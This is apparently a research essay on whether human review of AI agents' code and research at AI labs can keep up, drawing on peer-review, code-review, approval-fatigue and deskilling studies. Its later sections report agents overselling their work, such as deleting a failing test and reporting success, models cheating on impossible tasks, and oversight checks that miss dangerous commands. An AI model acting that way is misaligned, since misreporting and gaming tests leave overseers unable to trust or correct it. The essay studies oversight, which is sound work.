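Unlike the data above, a study of US patent examiners shows what happens to the quality of decisions when the same reviewer gets less time. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) studied examiners who got fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. According to the summary in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), these examiners then searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Promoted examiners have more experience, which should have made their decisions better, though they may also work under less supervision.

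The lost time made the examiners more lenient, and code reviewers have a similar reason to lean towards approval. A reviewer who objects to a change has to explain the problem and look at the change again later, while approving the change takes one click. Unlike patents, code can be tested, which catches some of the mistakes a hurried reviewer lets through. Tests are less help when an experiment makes an unfair comparison.

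### When review continues in name only

Naito generalises from cases like this one. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time a reviewer needs to examine one properly, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if

**V × L ≤ C**

When there is more output than reviewers can handle, they have to leave some of it unread or read it less thoroughly, so they find a smaller share of the errors. The organisation still needs an accountable person to sign, so the approvals continue. Naito argues that if the overload persists, review will exist in name only.

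AI can increase L as well as V. Osmani points out that a human author usually understands a change before a colleague reviews it, but the reasoning behind an agent's change often gets thrown away. The reviewer then has to reconstruct it. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Agents could reduce this work by recording what they tried to do and which options they rejected.

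An organisation may not notice that its review has become a formality, because it sees only the faults that someone catches. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 faults and reviewers find 60 percent of them, catching 30 and missing 20. If the volume then rises eightfold and the detection rate falls to 20 percent, reviewers catch 80 of the 400 faults and miss 320. A manager who counts only the faults caught would conclude that review has improved.

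The same difficulty affects one of Anthropic's more reassuring findings. Its workforce study compared code that staff had agents write with code they wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to 박정환, staff were no more likely to delete or revert the agents' code than the handwritten code. This suggests that agents do not make more mistakes per line, but people revert only the mistakes they notice.

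Naito also doubts that hiring can solve the problem for long. If capacity stays fixed and the load grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of years until the load overtakes capacity is

**ln(capacity ÷ initial load) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)**

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of capacity, each doubling of capacity adds the same delay, however large the team already is. If the load grows 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years. Permanently removing 95 percent of the load, for example by exempting harmless code, adds 11.4 years. Adding the same number of reviewers every year lengthens the delay, but a load that keeps compounding still eventually exceeds what they can review.

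Output at the labs has grown much faster than 30 percent a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that code commits (saved sets of changes) by Anthropic's software engineers rose fivefold in six months. If the review load grew at that rate, doubling the number of reviewers would offset about two and a half months of growth, and exempting 95 percent of the load from review would offset about eleven. Commits may have become smaller, and growth this fast may not last. If the load only doubled each year, the 95 percent exemption would offset more than four years of growth, so how long any exemption helps depends heavily on how fast output grows.

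Naito restricts the argument to fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation answers for the errors, and anyone can submit work. Patent offices and scientific journals fit this description, but AI labs do not fully fit it because they decide how many agents to run. For a similar reason, Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload and better supervision may keep pace with it.

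A lab cannot review more than its people have time for, but it can keep the load within their capacity by running fewer agents or merging less of what they produce. Its review becomes a formality only if it lets the volume exceed that capacity. Competition makes it hard to hold back, but a lab can stop its own agents, whereas a journal cannot stop strangers from sending it papers.

Naito proposes capping the total load admitted to review. An institution would score each submission by features it can count, such as the pages and claims in a patent application, and delay submissions that would take the total over the cap. Counting requires no judgement about content, so it takes none of the reviewers' time. A lab could similarly count the lines and files in a change. In simulations with assumed values, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone.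 Naito has not calibrated the model on real institutions, and presents the cap as a way to gain time.

### Hiring more reviewers

Hiring more engineers does not by itself reduce how much code each engineer has to read. Anthropic tripled its total staff in a year, but the eightfold rise in code is per engineer. If engineers review one another's work, a new engineer who runs agents adds as much code to read as each of the others does. To reduce the load, a lab has to hire people who mainly review code or have its existing engineers spend less time producing it.

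Money is probably not the main obstacle, at least for merged code. If a reviewer costs the lab $2,000 a working day, including overheads, the 53 reviewers in the earlier example would cost about $106,000 a day. Those reviewers serve about 100 developers. If each developer used as much computing as OpenAI's median researcher, just over $600 a day, the agents would cost about $60,000 a day, and adding review would nearly triple the total cost. If each developer used $7,000 a day, like OpenAI's heavier users, review would add about 15 percent.

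Reading all the agents' output would cost far more. Seventeen readers for each engineer would cost $34,000 a day, more than fifty times the median computing bill. Osmani considers the idea that a person reads every line "over" because there is too much to read. He recommends that people sample the work and concentrate on changes where a mistake would be serious. The cost of reading full transcripts supports his view, but a lab could still choose to have all merged code read, by paying readers or using its engineers' time.

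Finding qualified people is harder. Someone who reviews training code has to understand the system it belongs to as well as the programming language. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for comprehension audits allows staff two months to re-establish understanding of an important system after its expert leaves, which gives a rough idea of how long a reviewer would need to learn one. Newcomers to a lab might need longer. At a fivefold rise every six months, the number of commits would grow by about 70 percent during two months of training.

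Anthropic's published hiring figures divide staff by seniority and by technical or non-technical role, so they do not show how many reviewers it hires. They do show that beginners are a shrinking share of its hires. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, although technical hiring overall kept growing. About a third of managers in machine learning, and a fifth in software engineering, said that AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

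In the short run this may help review, because hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on specific technical skills. Hochstein points to the longer-term problem that senior engineers start out as junior ones. If labs across the industry stop training beginners, they will eventually have fewer people who can judge an agent's work.

### Time spent managing agents

Wilmers and colleagues also found that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29 percent. The 22 percent figure has been widely reported, but it is a share of sessions, not of working time, so it doesn't show that staff spend over a fifth of their time checking agents.

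An automatic classifier produced the figure from a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. As 박정환 explains, it counted a session as meta-work if the employee was using Claude to write instructions for agents, plan or review other agents' work, build dashboards to monitor them, or document ways of working. The share could therefore rise even as people read less, because it includes sessions where an engineer asks one agent to review another's code but not time spent reading that code without Claude.

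In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, a fifth of the answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes, according to Token Runner. Technical staff who do not manage people also spend 16 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, which makes it harder to find five hours a day for close reading.

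## How often reviewers find the errors in front of them

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have plenty of time. To measure how often, researchers plant errors in a piece of work and count how many of them the reviewers report. Medical journals have run large experiments of this kind, which give a baseline for experts working without AI.

### What experts find in scientific papers

In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee of the medical journal BMJ and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected the number of errors they found.

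Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. All of them received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 percent. Two of the three groups received training after the first paper, but it helped only slightly. Individual reviewers differed a good deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the average of 2.58.

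A journal reviewer can make the right decision without finding every error, because one fatal error is enough to reject a paper. The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60 percent of reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't reject it. But a change to an AI lab's training code may contain only one serious fault, and a reviewer who misses it has no other reason to reject the change.

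Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but reviewers miss many real faults too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomised trials in which peer reviewers caught only a fifth of the places where papers left out information they should have reported. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Reviewers seem able to do better when the task is narrow. Chauvin et al. (2019) gave early-career researchers training and a tool for checking how trials were reported, and these researchers detected inadequate reporting more often than the journals' usual reviewers.

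Reviewers at a lab have advantages over journal reviewers because they can open the code, rerun the experiment and question the person who submitted it, but these advantages help only if reviewers use them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer found an apparent fault in a paper's code that would make the paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find it.

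### Experiments on code review

People who review code also accept wrong changes. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. They varied how complex the code was, whether the revision was correct, and whether its label named a human or an AI as the source. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no detectable effect.

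Developers describe themselves as more careful with AI than this result suggests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 percent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. Forty-four percent said they would block an AI-written change they still had doubts about, compared with 19 percent for a human-written change.

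The experiment is better evidence about detection because it measured whether people made the right decision rather than how careful they thought they were. However, it tested only the effect of a label, and other studies of labels have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 28 students in which those who knew the code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. They also cite an older study in which 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often.

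People sometimes accept AI output even when they know it may be wrong. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that researchers had altered to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way of scrambling data. Participants still tended to rely on it too much despite warnings. They were using AI advice rather than reviewing a finished change, but reviewers also have to notice when code that runs without trouble is unsafe.

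### An AI-written paper with 36 planted errors

An experiment led by Stanford researchers is closer to the work of an AI lab. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, had an AI system carry out a machine-learning project on proteins and had AI agents write it up as a paper. They then altered the paper in 36 places so that it misrepresented the code or the system's logs. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors, as if reviewing for a conference.

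Four of the reviewers, chosen at random, received only the paper and the code. They could search the code by keyword but could not use AI. Together they found one of the planted errors. The other four also received the project's full records and an AI agent that could search everything and answer questions. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average found | Share found |
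|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, three papers | 418–522 per paper | 9 major per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 | 29–33% |
| Queen and colleagues, paper and code only | 4 | 36 | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| Queen and colleagues, with records and AI agent | 4 | 36 | 3.5 | 9.7% |

Differences in the errors may account for some of the drop from about 30 percent to under 1 percent, so it doesn't show that AI-written papers are forty times harder to review. Queen and colleagues had removed the errors that an AI model rated as easy to find, along with those that were almost impossible to find in an hour. Many of the remaining errors could be found only by comparing the paper with thousands of lines of code, whereas a journal reviewer can spot biased randomisation by reading the methods section. Some of the 36 may also have been impossible to confirm without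 the logs, which the first group did not have. The second group's better result may therefore be partly due to the logs rather than the AI agent.

Four people are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If everyone had about the same low chance of finding each error, they could have found only one even if the true detection rate was almost 4 percent. The reviewers without AI reported 21 problems in total, and some of the 20 that matched no planted error may have been real flaws. The project had at least one real flaw, since an audit agent traced some of its predictions to test data that the system had downloaded despite instructions not to.

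Even with these limits, the result is a bad sign for review by reading. Given an hour and the code, qualified people missed nearly every false statement, and those who also had AI help missed nine out of ten. More time would presumably help, but an hour per experiment is already a lot for a lab that runs hundreds of agents.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to find

People or AI models planted the errors in these experiments. Errors that AI agents make on their own may be harder to find than human ones, according to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They imagine a lab that uses AI agents to help establish whether its next model is safe, and argue that even if no agent is trying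 to deceive anyone, the lab could end up with a convincing safety assessment that is wrong.

They argue in part that agents make mistakes people would not think to look for. In their example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goal and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name reveals the test to any model that sees it. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer might not check for it.

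Some evidence suggests that AI errors differ from human ones. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared Python and Java code by people and three AI models, and found substantially different patterns in the most common defects. But those were older models writing separate functions, and unfamiliar errors aren't necessarily harder to notice and may even stand out. To test whether reviewers miss a larger share of AI errors, researchers would have to give them a mix of comparable work by agents and people, containing errors that each made naturally. If reviewers found the same share of both, this part of the argument would fail.

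*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides an indirect test, using one company's data on how often developers fixed bugs soon after merging a change. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other changes. But they also opened more changes that added features, which suggests they were busier. After allowing for this, the difference was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, but it covers only the mistakes that someone noticed, as does Anthropic's finding on reverted code.

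Reviewers may also be working harder on AI code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that human reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Either the reviewers were more careful or the code needed more correction.

#### Training that rewards work which looks right

Bowkis and colleagues also expect training to make errors harder to see. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so the errors that remain are mostly those the raters overlook, as with reward hacking.

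This can lower the detection rate even while the work improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's work contains 80 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers find half of the obvious faults and 5 percent of the subtle ones. They find 41 and miss 59. Training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, leaving 28. Reviewers find 5 of these, so their detection rate has fallen from 41 to 18 percent, but they miss 23 faults instead of 59. The lab is better off unless it responds by accepting much more work. With eight times as much work, reviewers would miss 184 faults.

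Reviewers would find fewer errors if training taught models to disguise faults instead of avoiding them. Bowkis and colleagues see signs of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, though, and the developers did notice the cheating. Human researchers also have reasons to make their work look convincing, since journals and employers reward it. When an agent's reward comes from a reliable mechanical check, it has less to gain from impressing people. If detection rates stayed level as developers trained models more heavily on human approval, that would be evidence against the claim that training teaches models to hide their faults.

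#### Research questions with no quick test

Some research tasks also have no clear standard of success. A reviewer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but will find it much harder to judge whether a model's honesty on test questions shows that it will be honest in use. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy" and argue that human judgement on some of them is systematically wrong. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon the idea.

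*Tampered ML* (2026) shows how much people can disagree about what counts as a flaw in ordinary machine-learning research. The researchers altered experiment designs to introduce flaws, then asked people with graduate-level training to compare the original and altered versions. They explained each intended flaw and asked whether it was real and mattered. These validators accepted 166 of the 210 flaws and disputed the other 44, or 21 percent. In most disputed cases, they agreed that the method had changed but not that the experiment was clearly worse. Some saw the change as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

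The expert validators disputed a fifth of the flaws pointed out to them, so a reviewer who notices a flaw unaided may well let it pass as a matter of taste. But they accepted the rest, which suggests that much of experimental design has right and wrong answers. A few of the disputes arose because the descriptions left out context.

Other sciences correct mistaken judgements through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this, because a lab that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. This is the best-supported part of their argument, although it also applies to research done by humans. Labs can test their methods on weaker models, where mistakes are less dangerous, but those methods may not work on stronger ones.

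Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out how serious the problem is. Researchers could give non-experts work that specialists can grade, or have agents attempt research questions whose answers came out after the agents were trained. They could also tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many a team of reviewers finds. A high detection rate in such tests would weaken the case for pessimism. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, so their argument is mainly a prediction about harder work.

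### When the agent overstates its success

A reviewer with little time may read only the agent's summary, and a false summary can hide an error that would be easy to see in the work itself. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens in real use. Zhang works at Transluce, which develops tools for examining AI agents. The study covers 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public collection and the rest from Transluce's own work.

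An agent "oversells" when it makes overconfident, misleading or false statements about its work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had significant consequences. Severe overselling occurred in about 86 of 4,788 public sessions (1.8 percent) and about 4 of 3,627 Transluce sessions (0.1 percent).

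In one case, an agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so someone reading the full transcript could have noticed it, but someone reading only the summary would have believed that the task was complete.

If an engineer accepted the results of 50 sessions a week after reading only their summaries, about one severe case would get through every week at the public rate, and about one every 20 weeks at Transluce's rate. These figures exclude milder exaggerations. Because the two rates differ eighteenfold, a lab would have to measure the rate for its own agents and tasks. An AI judge scored the sessions using rules that Zhang's team had refined to avoid false alarms about severe cases.

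The rate probably also rises with the difficulty of the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test by OpenAI in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29 percent of attempts. Research often involves trying things that don't work, so agents may be most likely to overstate their success in the sessions where a lab most needs accurate reports.

A false report can also draw reviewers' attention away from the work that most needs checking. Labs can save time by having people look mainly at work that an agent describes as failed or uncertain, but those people may then miss work the agent has oversold. Giving the report to a more capable reader is not enough either. In another part of their study, Queen and colleagues gave AI auditors lists of 50 research claims, half of them falsified. On a scale where 1 means flagging every false claim and no true ones, the best auditor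 scored 0.965 with the full project record and 0.268 with the report alone.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors there were before review. A lab can estimate the number by having two people review the same work separately and comparing the errors they find.

Suppose Ana finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, so he seems to find about half of the errors that exist. If his 15 errors are half of the total, there are 30:

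**estimated total = Ana's errors × Ben's errors ÷ errors both found = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about five that neither found. The estimate also implies that Ana found 67 percent of the errors (20 out of 30) and Ben found 50 percent (15 out of 30). Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

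The calculation assumes that Ben is just as likely to find an error that Ana missed as one that she found. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the work really contains 40 errors. If Ana and Ben's finds were independent, they would have about 7.5 errors in common (20 × 15 ÷ 40). But both of them notice the obvious errors, so they have 10 in common, and the formula gives 30 instead of 40. Errors that neither of them can recognise don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

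Reviewers probably often miss the same errors. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often in all three papers, and the errors they tended to miss included those about a study's context. AI reviewers can overlap even more in what they miss. In a test described in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewed the same faulty function five times. Each time it raised the same irrelevant concern, missed the real bug and declared the code correct, so comparing the five reviews would not have revealed the bug.

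Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with combining research results. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the probability could be as high as 20 percent. Reviewers who share the assumption are unlikely to question it in any of the papers.

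The two-reviewer estimate can also be too high. If Ana mainly checks the code and Ben mainly checks the statistics, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. It rises to 37.5 if they have 8 errors in common instead of 10, and falls to 25 if they have 12. Someone also has to confirm that the items on both lists are real errors, and the disputes in *Tampered ML* suggest this will not always be easy.

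A lab can make the estimate more useful by choosing reviewers with different backgrounds, having them cover the same material, and keeping them from discussing it or reading the agent's summary first. When both reviewers have checked everything, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum, especially for sabotage, because a weakness that a model hides where neither reviewer looks doesn't change the estimate.

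## What routine approval does to attention and skill

The detection rates so far come from people who reviewed a few pieces of work, often in a single sitting. Reviewers at AI labs do this every day, and most of what they approve is fine. They may pay less attention because the agent is usually right, and they may lose skill because they no longer do the work themselves.

Attention and skill need different tests, though people often confuse them. Researchers can measure attention by counting how many of the AI's errors people catch while working with it, and skill by seeing how well people work without it. The remedies also differ. An expert who has stopped checking closely can start again the same day if given a reason, but an engineer who never learned how the training code works will miss a fault in it even when checking carefully.

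### Attention when the machine is usually right

Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious fault, a careful check takes ten minutes, and the reviewer finds 30 percent of the faults (these numbers are invented). The reviewer then spends about 56 hours checking for each fault found. If the agents improve until only one change in 1,000 is faulty, that rises to about 556 hours. At that fault rate, a colleague who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9 percent of the time. Even 556 hours may be worth spending if the fault would have spoiled a large training run, but reviewers notice the time they spend and seldom see the damage they prevent.

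Claude Code's permission prompts show on a small scale how routine approval can weaken attention. For a long time, users had to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97 percent of the prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that rate alone is little evidence of inattention. The company therefore also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when that prompt came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more others.

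The drop from 17 to 5 percent looks like approval fatigue. Some of it may instead reflect differences between testers, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also using the study to promote an automated replacement for the prompts, so it benefited from a low human score. But 86 percent of dangerous commands got past the check, and the true rate would have to be much lower for the check to be a safeguard.

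Mitchell and colleagues make a broader argument about approval fatigue in a position paper that reports no experiment of its own. Their evidence on agents is largely developers' accounts, including one from a developer who found the approval loop "stultifying", and research in which developers grew mentally distant from code they had to review. They also cite older work on automation and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers were not reviewing anything, so that study is only loosely relevant.

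Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they add that the damage could spread to the models. If developers train models on tired people's approvals, the models will learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it as a whole. They support one link by citing research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They recommend that labs check approvals against an independent measure before training on them, which could break the loop.

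They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, which requires following a long plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to think that supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### What makes people accept a wrong suggestion

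*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that separates some of the possible causes. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, and varied three things at random.

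| What the researchers varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | With the extra step, fewer rejections, both justified and unjustified; accuracy 68%, against 66% without it |
| Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus | No meaningful difference |

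Someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43 percent, so these people were checking, though not very successfully.

In the first row, people who had to supply a correction let more wrong figures through, which fits the idea that they avoided the extra work. But they also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, though the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. In AI research, missing a fault is worse than taking a needless second look, because the second look takes an hour and the fault may end up in the next model. A review form that makes it laborious to object could therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still make the lab less safe. Beck and colleagues suggest that where this matters, one group should judge the work and another should correct it. In code review, that would mean letting a reviewer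 flag a change without having to write up what is wrong with it.

The second row shows that three consecutive correct figures made nobody less careful. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a reliable machine makes people less careful, because three figures are few and at least four of the ten were wrong in every version of the experiment. Nobody had time to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. The experiment provides good evidence about effort and first impressions, but little about the effects of months of routine approval.

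Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than money. Among the roughly 1,200 who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate than the sceptics. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people do, which would be a problem for a lab that relies on them as reviewers. But the study could not assign attitudes at random, so something else may explain the difference, and the participants were online workers, who may differ from specialists in this respect.

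Participants would have missed some of the errors however carefully they checked. They caught 82 percent of garbled numbers and about 77 percent of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors they could spot only if they understood the rules for counting emissions.

### Experts doing their own kind of work

Online workers and hired testers have little reason to care whether a stranger's figures or commands are right. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this explains much of the automation bias in the literature. Among the studies they collected on AI systems that explain their recommendations, nine found automation bias and four did not. Of these nine, five used online workers on tasks outside their experience, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend,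 and two used people with expert training on tasks that were not part of their work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that were part of their job, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such tasks.

This is the best reason to hope that an engineer at a lab does better than Anthropic's testers, but it is only a pattern across a handful of studies that also differed in other ways. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking something already in front of them. A small study can also miss a real bias.

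Doctors who use a diagnostic aid want the right diagnosis, but engineers who review an agent's change want it merged as well as correct, especially if they asked for it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that work be approved by someone who does not gain from its approval. Supervision of coding agents often goes against this recommendation, because the same person sets the task and approves the result.

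### Experienced users who stop approving each step

Users of Claude Code can approve the agent's actions one at a time, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how the choice changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40 percent. But interruptions also rise, from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks something or is cut off.)

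Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed their strategy rather than become neglectful. By its account, new users check every action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in. The technology site The Decoder was more skeptical, writing of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The argument for Anthropic's reading is that people catch few dangerous commands when they approve each action. If they refuse only 5 percent of those commands by the fiftieth prompt, a user who stops using the prompts and watches the agent instead loses little protection.

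The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is measured per turn, and an agent that runs freely may do more in each turn. If the average turn grew from 5 actions to 15 while interruptions rose from 5 to 9 percent of turns, interruptions per action would have fallen from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. Not every interruption is a correction, either. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and the user had enough help to continue alone in 7 percent.

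Harder work also seems to get less supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. These figures are Claude's estimates, and they miss any review that happens later in a customer's own systems. The agent can partly make up for reduced supervision by asking questions. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. This helps when the agent recognizes and admits that it is unsure, but doesn't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong or has something to hide.

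Other habits look more like people getting rid of a nuisance. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission checks, and that 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about a certain type of command.

When someone is following a session, letting the agent run and interrupting it when necessary is probably better supervision than approving every command. This only works while the person is watching. An engineer running a dozen agents in parallel can follow one or two of them, and the rest are unsupervised until they finish. To measure what experienced users catch, researchers would have to plant the same faults in both kinds of session and count how many the users stopped in time in each.

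### Skill that people lose or never acquire

The clearest experiment on skill is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python regularly and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The researchers tested the skills a supervisor of AI would need (finding bugs, reading code and understanding the concepts) and left out questions on writing code.

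The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01) and was largest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could have been due to chance. Some participants spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they used up the time it saved them.

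Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use. Those who handed over the whole task were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Those who asked for explanations along with the code scored 68 percent, and those who asked only about concepts scored 65 percent. The six patterns cover only 26 people, who chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able.

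People failed to acquire this skill in a single session, which is different from losing skill they already had. Failing to acquire it may be the more pressing problem for a lab. Its systems change constantly, and engineers now use agents for work outside their own specialism, so they often review kinds of code they have never written.

The experiment also bears on the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that overseeing AI itself wears people down. Participants who questioned the AI's code closely were reviewing it, and they learned the library about as well as anyone. Close review may therefore be good practice, though people who approve code without reading it get no practice.

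Evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could explain part of the drop.

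A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
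|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

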